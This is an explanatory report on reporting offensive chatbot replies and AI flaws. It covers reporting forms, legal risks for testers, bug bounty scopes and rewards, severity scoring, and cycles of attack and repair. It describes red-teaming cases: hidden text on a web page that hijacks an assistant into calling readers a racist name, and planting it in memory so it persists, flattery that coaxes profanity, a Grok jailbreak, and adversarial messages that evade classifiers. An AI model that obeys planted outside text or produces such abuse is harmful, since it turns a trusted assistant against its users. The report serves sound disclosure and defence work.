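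A good report may fare worse if its author is little known. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that reviewers had treated differently. The person with the higher reputation score got the better outcome in about 60 per cent of the pairs, and the person with the lower score did in 25 per cent. The scores were equal in the rest. Reviewers may have favoured familiar names, but this evidence can't establish that, because accepted reports raise a person's score and rejected ones can lower it. The scores therefore partly reflect the decisions they are supposed to explain. Some pairs also involved different companies, which may reasonably disagree about whether the same bug matters.

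McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system to reduce the panel's work. It would probably save time, but it could put people with local knowledge at a disadvantage. The Korean participants who drew out stereotypes about regional universities found faults that an outsider might miss, yet most of them would presumably have joined a bounty platform with no reputation. A company that filters reports this way should at least have someone read a sample of newcomers' reports.

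### Twelve forms and a possible replacement

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd was the shortest, with seven fields, and the form from MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI was the longest, with 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Many AI researchers did not know some of these channels existed.

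A person who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company. Developers show little sign of passing reports to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Some people give up on the forms and post their jailbreaks on social media.

In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, a single form meant to replace this repetition, at the machine-learning conference ICML. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

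The reporter can then download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, such as the developer of a model the reporter names. It also produces a machine-readable version that other organisations can convert to their own formats.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. This is good evidence that people can use the form. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or quicker fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

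A single shared form may also move work from reporters to recipients. Security researchers warned that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood the system, and several recipients may each investigate the same report without realising it. A central collection of unfixed flaws could also attract attackers, although FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally.

### Other places to send a report

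The simplest way for an ordinary user to report a reply is a feedback button or a content form. A button is quick to use but is a poor way to submit 200 conversations. OpenAI's content form is for users and developers who see replies that break its policies. Bounty programmes frequently exclude such replies, so a content form may be the right place to report an insulting one, though it offers no payment.

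The table describes five of the surveyed channels, as the researchers found them between July 2025 and January 2026. AVID is the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of AI failures. The last column shows whether the process includes a way to publish the report.

| Channel | Main use | Fields (compulsory) | Anonymous? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI content form | Replies that break OpenAI's content policies | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No |
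| CERT/CC | Security vulnerabilities, including those that affect several companies | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities and other failures in AI systems | 10 (9) | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that news media have covered | 19 (7) | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any company's AI | 13–19 (6) | No | Yes |

CERT/CC is a sensible choice when a security problem involves several companies and the reporter needs help reaching them, such as when a planted review takes control of many shops' chatbots. Its form covers vulnerabilities, so a chatbot that is merely rude after some teasing probably wouldn't qualify. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty and disclosure platform for AI that passes reports to the companies affected.

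An incident database records what has gone wrong so that other people can look for patterns. A reporter can't rely on it to get one chatbot fixed. The sofa tester's case would not suit the AI Incident Database unless the press had covered it.

None of the 12 systems belongs to a business that, like the furniture shop, only builds on somebody else's model. To report a problem to such a business, the tester would have to start with customer service and might reach a person who has never seen the system prompt. If she also suspects that the model is at fault, she can send the same evidence to its developer, provided she can find out who that is.

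The tester should tell every recipient whether she has published the fault or plans to. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that knowing this helps them decide which reports to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about it on their forms. Publishing a fault can warn users and other businesses, but it can also show people how to exploit it before anyone has fixed it. McGregor and colleagues consider what to publish, and when, an open question.

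### The tester's legal position

A responsible tester can still lose her account if the company's terms forbid attempts to produce harmful text, as happened to the laboratory that OpenAI cut off. She then cannot repeat her trials or check whether a fix has worked.

Criminal law is a less likely problem but a more serious one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Typing questions into a public chatbot is very different from breaking into a server. The doubt concerns testers who deliberately get round a model's refusals, particularly if the company has forbidden it. Albert, Penney and Kumar, whom McGregor and colleagues cite, put the question in the title of a 2024 paper, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

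Copyright law can also apply, because US law restricts bypassing the technical locks on protected works, including software. The US Copyright Office has exempted some research, but Longpre and colleagues describe the exemptions as limited. An exemption for security research may not cover research into insults or stereotypes.

A safe harbour would reduce these risks by protecting people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A company can promise not to sue them or close their accounts, and a legislature can change the law. McGregor and colleagues want protection for independent testing even where a company has no formal reporting programme. They point out that security researchers and companies took decades to build a productive relationship, and fear that the relationship between AI companies and people who report flaws could start out hostile.

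These protections were still incomplete in 2026. Longpre and colleagues call them essential but accept that a better form does not settle who is liable for what. They also mention initiatives by the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to protect researchers who work within authorised disclosure schemes. The restriction to authorised schemes is a problem for people who test for offensive replies, because bounty programmes often exclude problems with content. If a company promises to protect only testing within its programme's scope, someone who looks for slurs may have no protection.

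Before starting, a tester should check whether the company's promise covers content testing, and whether it protects her from account closure as well as lawsuits. The promise may not bind the other companies whose models or filters are part of the product. It does not bind a prosecutor either, although written permission would help the tester show that she was authorized to use the system as she did.

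### Sexual material involving children

A tester can usually save a racist reply, count it and attach it to a report. But testing for sexual material involving children may itself be a crime. In Britain it is illegal to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including those generated by AI, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A tester who gets a chatbot to produce such an image has therefore created illegal material, and may commit a further offence by sending it to the company.

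Longpre and colleagues call these "strict-liability" cases, in which a person may be guilty without bad intent. Of the 12 systems they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on such material. Google's bounty programme directed researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content.

The law also hinders developers. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025), Britain's Home Office acknowledged that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI could produce such images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The same was true of tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or confirm that a change had worked.

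That month the government announced that it would let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child safety charities, examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. It also planned a group of AI and child safety experts to oversee the work. The group would guard against leaks and support the researchers, since the testing could affect them emotionally, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

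The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (SHLA, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

Besides images of children, the list of offences includes publishing obscene material, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. These laws cover more than pictures, so they may also apply to people who test chatbots that produce only text.

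The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but that did not authorise anyone to begin testing. Ministers must first draft the regulations and get Parliament's approval. The Home Office must then authorise each tester, which needs no further vote. A company or charity would need both the regulations and its own authorisation to rely on the defence.

The scheme is sensible, because a developer can't fix a safeguard that nobody may lawfully test. It is unlikely to help independent volunteers, since the government designed it for organisations with a legitimate need and its conditions may be demanding. It also applies only in the United Kingdom, so testers elsewhere have to follow their own country's law.

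Someone who comes across such material by accident should not try to reproduce it, copy it or attach it to an ordinary report. FLARE-AI stops the normal submission in these cases and directs the person to a specialist body. The child safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted named the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Both can explain what evidence they may lawfully accept. The experts also recommended that FLARE-AI accept a separate, sanitised report without the sensitive material. Some wanted to limit this report to fixed fields that name the model and flag the risk, so that nobody would have to describe the material in detail.

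## Which reports do companies treat as severe and pay for?

The large AI companies pay most for flaws that expose private data or let an attacker act through someone else's account. Some also pay well for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. The companies usually accept reports of offensive replies but seldom pay for them, even well-documented ones.

### How Microsoft sorts reports

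Microsoft publishes the guidelines its security staff use to sort reports about AI systems. They rate the severity of a security fault by what an attacker could do with it, and also consider how easy it is to exploit. Suppose an assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email. If the attacker can then steal the reader's data without the reader doing anything, Microsoft rates the fault Critical. If the reader first has to click on something, the rating is Important. Faults that reveal a model's training data are rated from Important down to Low, depending on how confidential the data is.

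Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating and decides only whether each one is in or out of scope for investigation. Its guidelines describe 11 kinds, and four of them cover most offensive replies:

- Hate speech includes content that encourages discrimination or harassment because of race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic.
- Sexual content includes graphic material and anything that promotes sexual violence or exploitation.
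- Inappropriate language includes profanity, slurs, insults and derogatory remarks.
- Fairness covers unequal treatment or worse service for particular groups of people.

Microsoft says context also matters and names three factors: the depth of the model's response, the availability of the information, and the nature of the user's interaction. The first two suit requests about weapons, where an answer is worse if it is detailed or hard to find elsewhere. They are less useful for insults, which anybody can find or invent, though depth might still separate a passing slur from a page of racist argument. The third presumably includes whether the user asked for the abuse. Microsoft gives no weights for the factors, so a tester can't work out its decision in advance.

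The missing rating also affects payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, pays only for faults of at least Moderate severity, with rewards from $100 to $30,000. A fault that manipulates the model's replies can earn $8,000 if it is Critical and $1,000 if it is Moderate, but an incomplete report earns a tenth of that. The rules also explicitly exclude content issues, though testers can still report them through the same online portal under the heading "AI derived harm". For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft specifically excluded content that appears "offensive".

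### From "bad things" to "rude language" at OpenAI

OpenAI has excluded most reports about the content of model replies from its security bounty since the programme began in April 2023. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that the top reward was $20,000 and that incorrect or malicious content would earn nothing. In the rules in force in November 2025, OpenAI warned readers in capital letters not to skim the exclusion and gave "Getting the model to say bad things to you" as an example. Content could qualify only if it also had a security impact that staff could verify directly.

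OpenAI sent testers with content reports to a separate form and did not pay for those reports. Its safe harbour still covered research on model issues that followed the rules, so these testers had no less legal protection than security researchers. OpenAI also said it might reward academic work on model safety in very limited cases.

OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, assistants that can act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending messages. OpenAI pays for attacks that use somebody else's text to hijack a victim's agent, and for some other harmful actions by agents. It also covers leaks of the company's own information and ways to get round account bans. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty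 Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a tester must report a severe problem that recurs consistently and recommend clear steps for dealing with it.

OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50 per cent of the time, but its announcement doesn't set a number of trials. The number matters when the success rate is near 50 per cent. If an attack works in 14 of 20 trials, or 70 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval by Wilson's method is 48 to 85 per cent. With the same success rate in 200 trials, the interval is 63 to 76 per cent.

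The condition saves staff time, because an engineer who makes five attempts has a 97 per cent chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works half the time, but only a 27 per cent chance if it works 6 per cent of the time. However, the condition is a poor measure of harm. If 10,000 people's agents read a planted page, an attack that works 6 per cent of the time would still hijack about 600 of them.

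OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives "rude language" as an example of a result that earns nothing. It makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have specific steps for fixing them. An offensive reply could qualify in principle, but outsiders would find it harder to suggest specific fixes than to show harm, because they can seldom tell which part of the system is at fault.

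OpenAI has since widened the pay gap between the two programmes. In November 2026 it raised the top reward for a security fault to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### Large rewards for universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks earn large sums. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2025) raised the limit to $25,000 the following May, and by March 2026 it was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). In that programme, which is for biological threats, Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

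OpenAI runs a similar programme. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions with a single prompt. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 on 9 July and made the programme permanent. Both companies choose the participants and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

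These rewards are hard to win. During a week-long Anthropic challenge in February 2025, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's public security bounty exclude reports of jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic asks people to email those reports to its model safety staff instead.

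### Google, Meta and xAI

When Google extended its bounties to generative AI in 2023, it excluded forbidden content that people generated in their own sessions. The dedicated AI programme it opened in October 2025 also excludes content, which Google wants people to report through its products' own feedback tools. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the highest rewards are for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product such as Search or Gemini. Bonuses can bring the total to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

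Meta pays for privacy and security flaws in its language models, including ways to extract training data. As of April 2026, its scope rules don't mention offensive replies. xAI asks people to email jailbreaks and prompt injections to its safety team. xAI's February 2026 rules tied bounties to security impact and excluded faults that affect only the person exploiting them.

A tester may also have trouble showing xAI that a rude reply is a fault. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) quotes the terms of service, which warn that Grok may respond with coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or write suggestively. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard had found a prompt that made Grok produce sexual or violent images without explicitly requesting them. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard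 replied that repeated attempts could eventually work. xAI, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not comment.

The table shows the latest rules or rewards described above.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Security faults rated Moderate or higher | $30,000 | Excluded, but testers can report them |
| OpenAI security | Security faults | $172,000 with bonuses | Excluded in the 2025 rules unless they have a security impact |
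| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, account abuse and similar risks | $7,500 | Rude language excluded; some other harms considered case by case |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks on set questions | $50,000 | Not covered |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Not covered |
| Google AI | Attacks on accounts, data and services | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Excluded; feedback tools instead |
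| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | At least $500 if it pays | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Security faults that affect other people | $20,000 | Jailbreaks go to the safety team |

Many smaller companies offer much less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* counts 96 AI vendors with no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, not even a security email address. Another seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible. The bank Nubank also excluded AI reports but described the exclusion as temporary.

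### Why companies don't pay for offensive replies

OpenAI explained in its security rules that it wanted reports of model safety problems to go to its researchers, because these problems often need substantial research and are not separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives further reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but its staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and any model may have an infinite number of them. Even with a clear video, staff may fail to reproduce a reply. They then don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only once in a hundred attempts.

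Paying for every variant would be very expensive. Perez and colleagues' simplest automated method drew 18,444 replies that their classifier flagged as offensive. At $50 each, the price that DEF CON's organisers briefly paid for a single interesting prompt, those replies would cost $922,200. Many would come from the same few weaknesses, and some would be false alarms.

The argument that offensive replies have no discrete fix is weaker. A jailbreak that produces biological instructions is no easier to define as a single bug than one that produces slurs, yet OpenAI will pay $50,000 for it. Some offensive replies also have a fairly specific cause. For example, xAI traced Grok's July 2025 posts to a few lines of instructions.

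Weapons do justify the extra trouble, as the companies can argue, but their biology programmes also show how to make it manageable. The organisers fix the questions beforehand, choose the participants, define success and keep the top reward for a method that works widely. A company could do the same for demeaning replies, for example by writing 50 ordinary questions about different groups and paying for evidence of a systematic failure rather than for each bad sentence. That would largely solve the problem of duplicates, but raters would still disagree over what is demeaning, so the company would need several judges for each reply and a rule for close votes.

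A company that excludes all reports about content treats a user who worked for half an hour to get a swear word the same as one who asked an innocent question and received a slur. The argument about a user's own session is persuasive in the first case but fails in the second, because that user is the victim even though nobody else sees the reply.

### What happens when nobody pays

Critics of these exclusions can also argue that if companies don't pay outsiders to look for stereotypes, the people who find them will often be the people they insult, who must then document the problem without pay. They can also point to Google's report that academics and bounty hunters had consistently asked it to include more, and were particularly interested in jailbreaks.

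But paying for each success could make things worse for some of these people. Kim and colleagues' participants became distressed while drawing out stereotypes about themselves, and a bounty would reward them for continuing. Paying people for their time avoids this. Google planned to offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems. A grant can pay someone to search carefully even if she finds nothing, and it gives her no reason to submit many variations.

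Rewards also affect what some testers look for, as the large number of $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON shows. A skilled tester who could earn up to $172,000 for a security fault has little financial reason to spend a week measuring how an assistant talks about disabled people.

Companies can reply that theft of private data deserves more attention than most offensive replies, and that they already pay staff and contractors to test content. Anthropic, for example, paid hundreds of crowdworkers to do this. Neither OpenAI nor Google gives figures showing how many more content faults a bounty would find. Without such figures, the strongest argument is for a small trial bounty limited to failures in ordinary use, since paying for every insult a tester can coax out would mostly bring in duplicate reports.

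### Programmes that do pay for forbidden content

Mozilla's bounty platform, 0DIN, is an exception to the general pattern. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards to produce restricted content. It covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and others, so a tester may earn money for a jailbreak that the model's own developer would not reward. For several models, 0DIN excludes content about illicit substances or copyright violations. It doesn't list insults or slurs as either included or excluded, so a tester would need to ask whether they qualify before relying on the money.

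Red-teamers can also earn money from contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. But the organisers choose the targets, and an offensive reply earns a prize only if it is one of those targets.

### What makes a report severe

The most detailed recent proposal for rating jailbreaks deals with hacking. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

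If the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's existing abilities, the scoring stops and the level is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December of that year would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

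This makes sense for hacking but would be a bad rule for abuse. Anyone can write an insult without a chatbot, so every insult would rate 0, including one that a chatbot sends to a frightened teenager. The harm comes from receiving the reply. A scale for offensive replies therefore needs to take account of the recipient as well as the attacker. The companies' rules and the cases earlier in this report suggest seven criteria, although none of the programmes in the table combines them in this way:

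- **Gravity** is how much damage the reply could do to someone who receives it. Encouragement to self-harm is far graver than a swear word.
- **Who is harmed** separates a tester who asked for abuse from a user who didn't, and from third parties such as the target of a taunt.
- **Ordinary use** is whether someone could meet the reply without trying to provoke it.
- **Reach** is the number of people likely to receive it.
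- **Reproducibility** is how often the failure recurs under stated conditions.
- **Added capability** is what the failure lets an attacker do that he couldn't easily do already.
- **Fixability** is whether the company can do something specific about it.

Estimating how many people a problem affects requires usage figures as well as a failure rate. Suppose an assistant has 3 million conversations a month, one in 1,000 includes a certain kind of question, and 8 per cent of the answers to it are demeaning. About 240 people a month would receive a demeaning answer (3,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.08). An outsider usually knows only the failure rate, so the company has to supply the other two figures.

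Companies treat flaws that are hard to fix in opposite ways. OpenAI's case-by-case exception allows rewards only for flaws with specific remedies, while Anthropic's draft scale lets reviewers raise the severity of a jailbreak that has no near-term remedy. Both approaches can be right, because a flaw that nobody can fix may be very dangerous even if paying for more reports of it achieves little. Companies should therefore decide severity and payment separately.

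Gravity should also be able to outweigh the other criteria, because some replies need urgent attention even if nobody can reproduce them.

### Three reports, sorted

Consider three invented reports about a general-purpose assistant.

In the first, a tester spends 40 messages flattering and daring the assistant until it swears at her. She repeats the conversation 50 times, and it swears in three of the repeats.

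In the second, a tester asks 200 times for career ideas for her deaf son. In 18 of the replies, the assistant suggests that deaf people learn slowly and should look for work that needs little thought. She asks the same question 200 times about a hearing son and never gets such an answer.

In the third, a tester hides text on a web page she owns. She then uses a second account of her own to ask the assistant to summarize the page, so that no real user sees the result. In 140 of 200 trials, the assistant calls the reader a racist name.

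The ratings are judgements, and another reviewer might reasonably move some of them up or down.

| Criterion | Coaxed profanity | Stereotype about deaf people | Planted web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Low | Moderate, or higher if a deaf child reads it | Moderate, or higher if the text threatens the reader |
| Who is harmed | Probably nobody | The family and other deaf people | A reader who did nothing to invite abuse |
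| Ordinary use | Very unlikely | Yes | Yes, for anyone who asks about the page |
| Reach | Small | Potentially large | Depends on how many people's assistants read it |
| Reproducibility | 6% | 9% | 70% |
| Added capability | None | None | Strangers can abuse users through a trusted assistant |
| Fixability | Little need for a special fix | Uncertain without knowing the cause | The company can work on how the assistant treats outside text |
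| Overall severity | Low | Moderate to high | High |

**The coaxed profanity** is the easiest case to classify. OpenAI's exclusions describe almost exactly this case, Google's objection about a user's own session applies fully, and Microsoft treats it as a content issue and pays no bounty. The tester can report it through a feedback form but can expect no payment. 0DIN's rules leave some doubt about whether swearing counts as restricted content. The report would matter more if she also showed that the same flattery produced dangerous instructions, although the biology programmes accept only selected participants.

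The gap between harm and payment is largest for **the stereotype**. An innocent question triggers it, it affects people who can't easily protect themselves, and the comparison with a hearing son makes it very unlikely to be chance. It appears to fit Microsoft's description of fairness and perhaps that of hate speech, but Microsoft would only decide whether to investigate. Google and Anthropic have channels for reporting it but exclude it from their bounties.

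OpenAI's exception might apply, but OpenAI doesn't define a direct path to user harm, so its staff would have to decide whether contemptuous careers advice qualifies. The tester would also struggle to propose a specific remedy without seeing the system. 0DIN may not pay her either. It pays for getting past safeguards, and she simply asked a question, so under a literal reading of its rules she might have had a better chance if she had used a trick.

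**The planted web page** has the best chance of being accepted, because the victim is someone other than the attacker. The trick that made Grok post abuse through users' profiles in August 2026 worked in a similar way. The success rate is well above the 50 per cent OpenAI requires, but the attack must also make an agent take a harmful action or leak data. OpenAI doesn't say whether calling someone a racist name is a harmful action. It also accepts other potentially harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material, but it is similarly unclear whether a racist name would qualify.

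A prompt injection qualifies at Google if it persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment, but changing the assistant's words isn't enough by itself. The tester would therefore have a stronger claim if the page planted an instruction in the assistant's memory and the abuse continued in later conversations. 0DIN has a separate category, with a listed reward of $5,000, for injecting harmful elements into the data a model reads or produces. The planted page appears to fit that category better than any other in these programmes.

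Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This injection affects the reader, but Microsoft also assesses content separately from security faults. If the page had made the assistant send the reader's private files to a stranger, Microsoft would probably rate the fault Important or Critical. Because the assistant only insults the reader, Microsoft's staff must first decide whether an insult can be a security impact.

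## How are reported failures fixed, and do the fixes last?

A company that accepts a report can often stop the exact failure within hours, but the quickest fixes are also the easiest to get around. Fixes that prevent a wider range of failures take longer and can make the chatbot worse at something else. Suppose the furniture shop accepts the tester's evidence that its chatbot insulted customers in 12 of 200 conversations and must decide what to change.

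### From a blocked phrase to a retrained model

The shop could block any reply containing "deserve the floor". An engineer can set this up in minutes and check it by replaying the 12 insults. But the block would miss "people like you should sit on the ground", and it would stop the chatbot from telling a loyal customer that they deserve the floor model at half price. To test the block fairly, the engineer should also try reworded insults and a sample of ordinary replies.

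Editing the system prompt is almost as quick. A new line could tell the chatbot never to mock a customer, even in fun. This would cover insults that nobody has listed, but the model may apply it unevenly. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested a model from the developer Mistral with a safety prompt added. The model refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but readily complied with nearly identical requests about trans and disabled people. To test its own edit, the shop should repeat all 200 conversations under the old and new prompts, and add some in which a customer makes an innocent joke.

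Changing a filter's cutoff may be enough to fix a reported failure. Teaching the filter to recognise a new kind of insult takes longer, because people have to collect and label examples. A filter that reads only the latest reply will miss insults that depend on earlier messages. After a fix, the chatbot's operator needs to count both the insults that still get through and the harmless messages that the filter now blocks.

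Limiting a feature is more drastic. The shop could end every chat after ten messages, much as Microsoft capped Bing's sessions, but that would also cut off customers with complicated orders. The limit also has to apply everywhere. xAI's limits on Grok's image editing reportedly didn't cover a separate version of Grok, so the engineer should try the forbidden action on every website and app that offers the feature.

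Retraining changes the model itself, so the repair can benefit every product built on it. The shop can't retrain the model and would have to persuade its developer to do so. The developer would then have to pay for examples and computing, and also for a full round of new tests, because training that removes insults may also change unrelated replies.

Changing the policy or documentation doesn't change the chatbot's replies. Such a change is the right fix if the rule was wrong or the developer can't support a particular use, as when the DEF CON panel ruled out legal advice as a use in OLMo's model card. The new wording takes minutes to write, but agreeing on it may take longer than retraining the model. The only way to tell whether the change worked is to see whether people use the product differently.

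A few polite replies after any repair are weak evidence that it worked. To be 95 per cent confident that the insult rate is now below 0.1 per cent, the shop needs about 3,000 independent conversations without an insult, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05.

### Three rounds of attack and repair

The founding experiment in repeated repair was *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), which borrowed its method from contests in writing secure programs. The researchers trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to filter out offensive messages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and asked the workers to attack the new version.

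They did this for three rounds and collected 1,000 messages in each. Workers could earn up to five points per game and had two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Workers in the later rounds had to fool the original classifier as well as the latest one, but this hardly affected the result, because fewer than 1 per cent of all the messages they submitted got past the latest classifier but not the original.

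For comparison, the researchers asked other workers to write 3,000 offensive messages, with no classifier to beat, and trained a separate classifier on those. The table gives each classifier's F1 score for offensive messages. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that are offensive and recall (R) is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100.

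| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired after round 1 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Repaired after round 2 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Repaired after round 3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Trained on ordinary insults | 82.1 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |

The zeros are by design, because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled the classifiers under attack. The repairs to old weaknesses mostly lasted. After two further rounds of training, the score on round 1 attacks was higher than it had been after the first repair. But a later version can miss insults that an earlier one would have caught. The classifier repaired after round 1 caught some of the round 3 messages, all of which had fooled its successor.

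The same column gives the best evidence that adversarial examples are more useful for training than ordinary ones. The classifier repaired after round 1 scored 32.1 with 1,000 adversarial examples, while the one trained on ordinary insults scored 13.7 with 3,000 examples. Neither classifier had been trained on the round 3 attacks or targeted by them.

The adversarial messages were subtler than the ordinary ones. People examined 100 messages of each type from the first round and found profanity in 13 ordinary messages and no adversarial ones. Negation appeared in 23 adversarial messages and 12 ordinary ones, and figurative language in 19 adversarial messages and 11 ordinary ones. Some workers evaded detection with phrases such as "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

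The repairs also led to more false alarms. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5 to 86.1 per cent over the three rounds, but precision fell from 85.3 to 71.4 per cent. Among 1,000 comments of which 100 are offensive, that means catching about five more offensive comments and wrongly flagging about 20 more harmless ones.

In a final round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score rose again, to 2.89, even though workers now faced the classifier repaired after round 3. Workers no longer had to say anything offensive outright. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but offensive as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt himself. The researchers then trained new classifiers on these conversations. The best one scored 66.4 with the earlier messages and 59.0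 without them, whereas a simpler design got worse with the extra text.

### How developers use red-team findings now

Microsoft applied the same cycle to the language models themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several rounds of testing and repair on the company's Phi-3 models, covering many kinds of harm. The red team finds the problems, and the product teams have to fix them. A weakness may need more than one repair, and a repair can create new risks, so Microsoft's team suggests that attackers and defenders keep working rather than stop after one round.

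The cycle of finding and fixing failures is unlikely to end, because theoretical work shows that if a model has any chance of producing a certain reply, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The practical aim is to make attacks take more money or effort than they are worth. This makes sense against fraudsters, but it doesn't quite suit offensive replies, because a customer who jokes about a late sofa isn't spending money or effort that the company could increase.

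OpenAI uses the results of automated attacks in training and in filters. It used its GPT-Red attacker while training GPT-5.6, and says it also widened that system's protection against universal jailbreaks found by automated testing. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it used new training methods to make the model itself more resistant. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and because they concern hacking, they are only indirect evidence about insults.

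A quick change to the system prompt can stand in for a slower fix in training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai, and said it was working on the problem in training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in September, still lists suicide and self-harm among the areas where the claude.ai prompt helped most in long conversations.

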